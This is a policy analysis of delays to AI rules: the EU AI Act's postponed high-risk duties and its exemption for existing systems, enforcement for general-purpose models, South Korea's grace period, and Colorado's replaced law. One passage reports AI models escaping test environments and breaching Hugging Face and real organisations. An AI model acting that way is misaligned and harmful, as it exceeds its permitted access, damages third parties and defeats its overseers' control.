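This is a reasonable ground for delay, since companies can hardly be blamed for not meeting standards that have not been written. But governments that were late with their own duties caused part of the problem. They also helped to extend the deadline for companies, because their ministers sit in the Council, which had to approve the postponement.

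The law then passed quickly. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to a briefing by Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. In Parliament's final vote on 16 June, 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Support fell from 89% to 65% of those taking part between the two votes, almost entirely because more members abstained. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

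| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Members voted on a package, so neither vote measures support for the delay alone. The package included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Legislators added it after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, welcomed the ban as part of a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept.

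The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's original proposal. European legislators can evidently impose a new rule quickly when victims can see what happened to them and the public is angry. Programs that wrongly reject job applicants rarely cause a scandal, and the same law postponed protection for those applicants by sixteen months.

### A trigger or a fixed date

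The Commission had proposed to make the start of the duties depend on its own formal confirmation that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, rather than simply to set new dates. These measures could include harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The duties would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the confirmation and to Annex I systems after twelve months.

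The proposal set backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so a confirmation could make the rules apply earlier than these dates but not later. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation trigger and made the backstops the only dates.

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Annex III start under the trigger | Annex III start in the final law | Annex I start under the trigger | Annex I start in the final law |
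|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties never start sooner under the final law than they would have under the Commission's plan, and they could start several months later. If the standards had been ready by October 2026, the Commission's trigger would have protected job applicants eight months earlier. If the standards are very late, the duties start at the same time under both.

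Fixed dates gave legislators certainty. Parliament's committees wanted them for predictability, and Arba Kokalari, the other lead negotiator, asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The trigger had drawn criticism from the start. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), a report from a British association of technology lawyers, warned that its uncertain timing could make the rules more complicated. Under the trigger, a company developing a hiring tool would not have known in autumn 2026 whether its duties began the following spring or the following winter. Six months' notice is also short for a provider that has to document how it collected its training data, possibly years earlier. Both Parliament and the Council had rejected the trigger by spring 2026, when the law firm A&O Shearman compared their negotiating positions.

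Fixed dates also removed a Commission decision that would have been difficult to supervise. The proposal did not define "adequate", so the Commission could have decided that its own guidelines were enough or waited for a complete set of standards. Companies wanting more time would have had strong reason to lobby it to wait, though the backstops would have limited the delay they could gain.

For machinery, the default did become weaker. The original Act would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. Under the amendment, the Commission is instead legally required to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the missing requirements do not take effect automatically. In an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), McNamara had warned that moving AI rules into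 sector-specific laws could delay standards in those sectors and amount to deregulation.

### A hiring tool sold before or after the deadline

A later start leaves people unprotected for sixteen months, and leaves some unprotected for longer because Article 111 of the Act exempts many systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply.

Suppose a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties begin, and a competitor launches a nearly identical tool on 3 December. The competitor has to assess the risks, check its data, prepare the documentation and complete a conformity assessment before it can sell its tool. The first company has to do none of this, and private employers who use its tool are also exempt from the duties for users. The Act's bans still apply to both tools, as do data protection and discrimination law.

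The exemption for private customers has no end date and covers future copies. In the amending regulation, the European Union explains that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, all later units of the same "type and model" are exempt as long as the design stays the same. So the first company could win a hundred new customers in 2030 without meeting the requirements. This explanation appears in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, and Article 111 does not mention types or models, so a court could in principle read the exemption more narrowly.

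The European Commission's *Recital 177*, which reproduces a paragraph of the original Act, explains that the exemption gives companies time to adapt and avoids disruption, in part by letting people continue to use the systems they have. That is a good reason not to make a hospital switch off a scanner it bought last year, but a much weaker reason to let the manufacturer keep selling the same scanner to other hospitals.

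The original Act contained the exemption, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment ties the cut-off to the new dates. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but now it may never have to. For AI in products, the cut-off appears to have moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties moved by only one year.

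The rules are stricter for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030, but that deadline applies to AI in the EU's own large databases for borders, asylum and policing, under a different paragraph of Article 111. The 2024 Act had already set the August date for public authorities, and the amendment did not change it.

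As a result, most police forces, border agencies and courts will have to make their older systems comply with the rules by 2030, while private employers, banks and insurers can keep using theirs unchanged indefinitely. The deadline depends on whether a system was "intended to be used by public authorities", so it is less clear whether it applies when a ministry buys a hiring tool that its maker designed for companies in general.

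### When a change ends the exemption

A system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The provider must then meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. The practical effect of Article 111 therefore depends on which changes count as significant, and the amended law does not list them.

According to Recital 177, a "significant change" means in substance the same as a "substantial modification", a term the Act uses elsewhere. Under Recital 128, this is either a new purpose for the system or a change that may affect whether it complies with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Rebuilding a hiring tool around a different language model would probably qualify, as would using it to decide which employees to dismiss, but changing its colour scheme would not.

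Systems that keep learning after their release are harder to classify. Under the Act, their automatic adjustments do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them and the original conformity assessment covered them. But an exempt system never had a conformity assessment. One could argue that every adjustment is therefore unplanned and ends the exemption, or that the adjustments are part of the existing design. Companies and inspectors will need an answer before December 2027.

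In November 2025, the Commission listed guidelines on substantial modification among its planned guidance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, found that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, was still developing them in June 2026. These guidelines could affect the reach of the high-risk rules more than anything in the dispute over dates. If changing a product's language model counts as a substantial modification, most exempt products that rely on such models will come under the Act within a few years, because developers retire old models. Otherwise, the exemption could last for decades.

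CERRE also stresses that AI systems change frequently, which gives some hope that fewer of them will stay exempt over time. But companies may avoid changes to keep the exemption. If the maker of an exempt hiring tool discovers that it marks down applicants over fifty, a small correction may not end the exemption, but a thorough redesign could bring in every duty the company has so far escaped. The company would then have an incentive to leave the fault in place or change as little as possible.

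### Objections to the delay

Critics pointed out most of these problems while the amendment was being negotiated. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that Article 111 was "a loophole". He expected companies to rush their products to market, especially the riskier ones, because those carry the heaviest duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely if it was sold before December 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems sold by then would never have to comply.

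They are right about what the law allows, but it is harder to predict whether companies will rush. An exempt product saves its maker the cost of compliance, but it cannot change much without losing the exemption, and a hiring tool built on a 2027 language model may look outdated by 2029. The exemption is probably most valuable for simple scoring programs that work on tables of data and can run unchanged for years, many of which are used by banks and insurers. Nobody will have a full count of the exempt systems, because their providers don't have to register them.

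Legislators could have delayed the duties without enlarging the exemption by keeping August 2026 as its cut-off. Companies could then have sold newer systems without meeting the duties until December 2027, when those systems would have had to comply. Companies would have had the same time to prepare, and they would not have gained an exemption by rushing newer systems to market before December 2027.

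Legislators were even stricter elsewhere in the same regulation. Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark its output so that computers can recognise it as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 received four extra months, until 2 December 2026, and then had to comply. Marking output is easier than rebuilding a medical device, which may justify a longer transition for high-risk systems, but it does not explain why private users of those systems should have a transition that never ends.

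The Commission defended its proposal as technical amendments that would help carry out rules already agreed. It estimated that the proposal as a whole would save companies and administrations between €297 million and €433 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments left the requirements and the range of regulated systems essentially as they were.

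That last argument is incomplete because, although the requirements for hiring tools are unchanged, applicants will go without them for another sixteen months, and longer if an employer uses an exempt tool. The Commission also published no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. Yet by the end of March 2026 Parliament and the Council had both chosen a different option, and keeping the old cut-off would have been another. A staff working document set out the Commission's reasoning and the views of those it had consulted, but did not compare the alternatives.

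The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The final regulation gives the opinion's date but not its content, so readers cannot tell from the regulation alone which advice the legislators took.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026, and the EU has only given itself more time.

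Some of the changes are more than cosmetic. The Act no longer covers machinery directly, and its narrower definition of a safety component will take some AI in other products out of the high-risk category. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that the matching duties in the Act can cease to apply. But the main requirements for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses stayed the same. If those requirements are badly designed, the delay has fixed very little, and their opponents will have the same objections when the new date approaches.

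### Who had a say

The Commission appears to have consulted widely. Three public consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew 513, and 106 smaller companies answered a separate survey. It also held many meetings with individual organisations and discussed its plans with governments. It reported that opinions converged on the need to simplify how some digital rules apply.

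These numbers are a poor measure of support for the delay. The spring consultations were about a strategy for AI adoption, a cybersecurity law and a data strategy, and included some questions about simplification. The call for evidence covered a package of changes to several digital laws. People could easily favour simpler paperwork without wanting to wait longer for protection against biased hiring tools.

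Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, also question who was consulted. Soares reports that, by their count, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organisations. Vranken described one consultation on AI policy in which only one of the eleven or twelve participants came from civil society. At a "reality check", an event where companies could describe their experience with the rules, the organisers held electronic votes on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

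Both groups oppose corporate influence and chose examples that support their case. Businesses pay the costs of compliance, so they were also bound to be well represented in a discussion of those costs. Even so, a poll only about costs to industry cannot show whether a rule is worth them. Job applicants and borrowers had no comparable event where they could describe how a delay would harm them.

The formal advisory bodies also had little time. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, gave its opinion on 18 March 2026, after the Council had settled its position. The Committee of the Regions, which speaks for local and regional governments, gave its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators announced their deal.

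The people affected by the delay were best represented in Parliament, where members voted on it in public. Voters can find out who supported the delay, and the law states the reasons for it. This openness does not give someone harmed by a high-risk system in 2027 a way to challenge the new date, but it is more than most people get when a minister fails to introduce a bill.

### Whether the new dates will hold

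The standards still matter even though the dates are fixed. The main argument for the first postponement was that the standards were late, and the same argument would support a second one equally well.

The amending regulation calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", partly to avoid further delays, but it sets no deadline for the standards. The Commission must, however, publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after their sale by 2 September 2027. If the monitoring guidance appears on the last permitted day, makers of hiring tools will have only three months to use it.

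Industry had plans for the extra time before the delay became law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from a trade association for technology companies, called for a pause so that legislators could examine whether the Act works in practice and where to improve it. This is a legitimate request, and a review could improve the Act. But a review still going on in autumn 2027 would provide another reason to wait, because companies would object to paying for compliance with rules that might soon change.

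Another postponement would need a new law, which the Commission would have to propose and Parliament and the Council would have to agree to before 2 December 2027. The first postponement took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose the new law by late March 2027, although a text that changed only the date could pass faster. Companies that have already paid to comply might oppose another delay, since it would help competitors that have not.

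A second delay would also automatically widen the exemption for existing systems. The 2024 Act set the cut-off at a fixed date, which legislators would have had to change openly. The amended Article 111 sets it at the date the high-risk duties begin. If legislators moved that date to December 2028, every hiring tool launched in the extra year would also be exempt.

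## Duties first and fines later in the European Union and South Korea

The amendment that postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties did not change the timetable for general-purpose AI models. Their developers have had binding duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine violators for the first year. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar design. Neither delay needs a new law to end it, because the duties are already binding. The two delays differ mainly in who can extend them.

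### Which models the EU rules cover

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The models' providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, and have a copyright policy. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

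The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and have a significant impact on the EU market. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and help with biological weapons.

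### A year without enforcement

Legislators wrote the delay into the Act. Article 113, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall also did not begin until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A fine can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

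The enforcement powers would begin on that date unless legislators stopped them. They could have done so when they amended the Act, but as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission added a less formal kind of leniency, a grace period for companies. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* reports that the Commission first offered it in private meetings and acknowledged the offer only after press reports. The published version covered companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the new duties. The Commission promised that if these companies did not carry out all their commitments immediately, its AI Office would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during the first year.

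This promise was a small concession, because the Commission could not have fined anyone that year. But it was made with much less accountability than the delay in the statute, which legislators had voted for in public and given an end date. Outsiders learned of the leniency for signatories from journalists.

### The Code of Practice

Like the high-risk rules, the duties for general-purpose models are broad and need more detailed guidance. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code to provide this guidance, with contributions from more than 1,400 participants. The Code was due in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025), but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

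Late guidance was also the main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties for model providers started on time, and the Commission made up for the late guidance by being lenient with companies that were trying to comply. That was probably easier with a few dozen providers than it would be with every maker of a hiring tool or credit-scoring program.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* counts twelve commitments in the Code: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. Under the transparency commitment, a company fills in a standard form about each model, covering such matters as its data, computing power and energy use. It keeps the form for at least ten years and shows it to the AI Office on request. The safety commitments concern only the most advanced models.

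Signing the Code is optional, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That list had 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight lesser-known organisations were no longer listed and one had joined, but all the large developers remained.

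### Older models

The Act gives providers more time to comply, until 2 August 2027, if their models were on the market before 2 August 2025. This deadline is in the third paragraph of Article 111, the article that exempts many older high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union rewrote the second paragraph and added a fourth, but left the third unchanged.

| Model reached the EU market | Duties apply from | Commission can enforce them from |
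|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Day of release | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 or later | Day of release | Day of release |

A company that launched a model in July 2025 therefore gets two more years to comply than one that launched a similar model a month later. It must then comply even if it has left the model unchanged, whereas the maker of an older hiring tool can stay exempt by not changing it. Legislators thought two years was enough for models that thousands of other products may depend on, which weakens the case for the permanent exemption.

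However, developers will have retired many of these models by August 2027, so the rules may never apply to them while they are in use. Others will still exist as downloaded copies, which documentation written in 2027 will not change.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. In the first, the AI Office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

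In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet. The European Commission could not yet compel either company to explain the incidents.

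According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission asked both companies about these episodes in October. It sent further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

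The year without powers explains only a little of this slowness. From 2 August, the Commission could have sent detailed questions about the breaches, but it apparently took at least two months to do so. Staffing may be part of the reason. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 amendment promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

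The Commission may also lack authority over what happened. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court rejects this reading, the Commission will not be able to use its enforcement powers in similar accidents, whenever those powers begin, unless legislators change the Act.

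Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Using the powers is politically risky. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation over a fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the pattern for years. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), organisations urged the Commission to go beyond asking questions and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where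 necessary. They also want it to check companies' declarations about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on them.

Outsiders have few ways to make the Commission act. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. Someone harmed by a model has no equivalent way to complain that its provider neglected these duties.

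### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* divides the act's duties into three groups. Providers of generative AI must label what it produces and label realistic fakes most clearly. "High-impact" AI in critical sectors such as energy, transport and finance needs additional safeguards. Developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare for safety incidents.

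The safety duties apply only to models above a threshold based mainly on the computation used in training. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. It also said that no domestic service counted as high-impact, because it took this category to mean fully automated systems. On the government's reading, two of the three groups of duties applied to almost nobody, and labelling was the main rule that companies had to follow.

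South Korea's science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not carry out fact-finding investigations or impose sanctions. Instead, it would focus on advising companies, including through a support desk for those unsure whether the Act covers them. Officials said they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

Press reports disagree about the legal form of this grace period. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, writes that the legislation includes it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026), published three days earlier, describes it as a government plan. The ministry's account fits an enforcement policy better, since officials have offered to lengthen the period, and only the National Assembly could do that if the Act fixed it at a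 year. Even if the period is set by government decree, ministers could extend it without a vote in the Assembly.

The first year ends on 22 January 2027, which is the earliest date for sanctions. The announced policy has a minimum length but no end date, so there is no deadline for starting sanctions. If the ministry continues to give only advice after that date, the duties will remain law but nobody will enforce them. The ministry can easily end or prolong this kind of deferral, because it can choose when to start investigating.

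Ending South Korea's delay in imposing fines may not change much. A company faces a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Foreign companies with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won or more, including OpenAI and Google, must appoint a representative in Korea. For a company exactly at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of a year's revenue, one thousandth of the EU's 3%. For large developers, the orders and the publicity are likely to matter more than the fine.

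### Compliance before penalties

The clearest evidence from the EU is the list of more than 30 companies that had published no training summary a year after the law began to require one. Without the total number of providers, the list does not give a compliance rate, but it shows that many companies did not meet even a duty that outsiders could easily check. Compliance with the other duties is harder to judge. The large developers signed the Code, but a signature does not prove that a company carries out the safety measures. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents model providers calls supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative". The AI Office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

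In South Korea, the Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that 98% had no system for complying with the Act. Nearly half said they did not know its details. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) uses the survey to argue that the country legislated too early, but the survey supports the case for a grace period at least as well. It measures how ready small companies were around the time the law took effect, not whether they complied during the following year, and the Startup Alliance was critical of the law.

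Supporters of this design expect regulators to learn from the period before penalties begin. Both governments made that harder by suspending investigations along with fines. The EU still required companies to notify it of the most advanced models and to report serious incidents, but it could not compel answers about what companies left out. The Korean ministry suspended fact-finding entirely, so it hears mainly from companies that ask for advice, which are probably not the ones most likely to break the rules. Either government could have postponed only the fines and kept the power to investigate from the first day. Honest companies would have had the same time to prepare, and officials would have had better grounds for deciding when to end the leniency.

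## Colorado's AI law, delayed and then replaced

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive American state law against discrimination by AI systems. Legislators postponed its duties once, then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before any of the duties had taken effect. The new law's duties start on 1 January 2027, but, as in South Korea, they probably won't be enforced at first, because the state's attorney general has agreed to wait while a company seeks a court order to block the law.

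### What the first law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that developed these systems, and "deployers" that used them, had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on age, race, disability and similar characteristics. If a company carried out the law's more specific duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

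These duties depended on how people used a system rather than how capable it was. A simple program for ranking job applicants could fall under the law, while a far more advanced model that only wrote software would not. Colorado's experience is therefore only indirect evidence of how rules for the most advanced models would fare, since those rules would cover far fewer companies and address different harms.

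The bill reached the Senate on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had approved the final text by 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. In a letter to legislators quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he praised their interest in preventing discrimination. But he signed "with reservations", and Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law applied. Its duties were not due to take effect until 1 February 2026, which left more than twenty months to make changes.

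### A rewrite that became a delay

Legislators missed the deadline. Reform attempts stalled in regular sessions, according to the National Law Review, and again in a special session that Polis called in August 2025. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names five other leading Colorado Democrats who pressed for a delay that year, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official with the power to enforce the law.

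The bill introduced in the special session would have repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). When legislators could not agree on a new version, they reduced the bill to a change of date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) replaces 1 February 2026 with 30 June 2026 throughout and leaves the duties unchanged. Its title still refers to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", although the bill contains none. Polis signed it on 28 August, two days after it passed the House, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

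As in the EU, the duties would have started on time if nobody had acted. In theory, this put pressure on everyone who wanted changes to agree on new terms. But legislators who disagreed about what the law should require could still agree to postpone it. A default in favour of the rule therefore offers much less protection when a delay is the easiest compromise.

Voters could have stopped the delay by filing a referendum petition within ninety days of the end of the session. The new date would then have needed approval in a statewide vote in November 2026, and the duties would have started on time. Nobody filed a petition, and the delay took effect on 25 November 2025. Voters could not petition against the 2026 replacement because legislators gave it a "safety clause", a declaration that it was necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety, which rules out a referendum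 petition in Colorado.

### The lawsuit and the agreed hold on enforcement

A working group convened by Polis published a proposal for a new law on 17 March 2026, but nobody had introduced it as a bill when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes four constitutional claims:

- The law violates free speech by making xAI change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's views, and by making it publish statements about bias.
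- It regulates business that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
- It is too vague, because it leaves key terms for the attorney general to define.
- It denies people equal protection, because it forbids some differences in treatment but permits others meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

xAI overstated the claim about vagueness. The law defines both "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", two of the terms in dispute, though it defines them broadly. The company also had help from the other side. KUNC reports that its complaint approvingly quoted criticism of the law by Polis and by Weiser, the defendant.

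Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). This was the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order on the subject. In its press release, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, the department objected that the law would require companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity.

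On 24 April xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case. They wanted to wait while the state reconsidered the law, according to StateScoop. Three days later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), a magistrate judge found "good cause" and approved the request. Under the agreement, enforcement can begin only after four steps.

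1. The attorney general adopts rules to carry out the 2024 law or whatever replaces it.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. Fourteen more days pass.

Companies will also not face penalties or investigation for violations they commit up to that fourteenth day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The agreement has no fixed end date, because the court can take as long as it needs to rule.

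Weiser had a practical reason to agree, because the legislature was about to reconsider the law and he might have spent months defending provisions it would soon remove. But he had also lobbied for the earlier delay, and both other parties wanted the law struck down, so nobody in the case had much reason to argue for enforcing it on time. Job applicants and tenants were not represented, and legislators did not vote on the hold. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group quoted in Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), complained that Colorado officials had "once again" chosen to delay protecting people from documented harms.

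### What the replacement kept and dropped

State senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law and the delay, also sponsored the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a person.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Care against discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | Dropped; existing discrimination law still applies |
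| Risk management programme | Deployers must run one and review it regularly | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Dropped |
| Information from developers | Uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination | Uses, limits, training data and instructions, but no account of tests for discrimination |
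| Notice before a decision | Required, with a description of the system | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

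The new law dropped the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination themselves. Under the 2024 law, an employer using a hiring tool would have had to check it for discrimination every year and report any it found. Suppose a tool scores applicants over 50 slightly lower than equally qualified younger ones. A rejected applicant of 55 can now find out that the employer used a tool, correct mistakes in her data and ask for a person to review the decision. She can still sue under older discrimination law if she suspects her age counted against her. But she cannot detect the bias from her own case, because it appears only when someone compares the scores of many applicants.

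Other provisions are clearer or stronger than before. The person who reviews a decision must have the training and authority to overturn it, and may not simply defer to the tool. Developers and deployers cannot use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination onto each other, except when a deployer uses a properly documented tool in a way its developer did not intend. A new Chatbot Safety Act contains a counterpart to the 2024 law's separate duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

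Unlike the EU, Colorado did not exempt older systems. The law applies to every covered decision made from 1 January 2027, whenever the company bought its tool, so an employer gains no lasting advantage by installing one early. But the law is narrower in other ways. It leaves out legal services and exempts many health-care organisations from most of its duties. It covers decisions about public benefits, but state officials say it does not bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two other organisations asked the attorney general to close some of the loopholes through rules.

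### Duties without enforcement from January 2027

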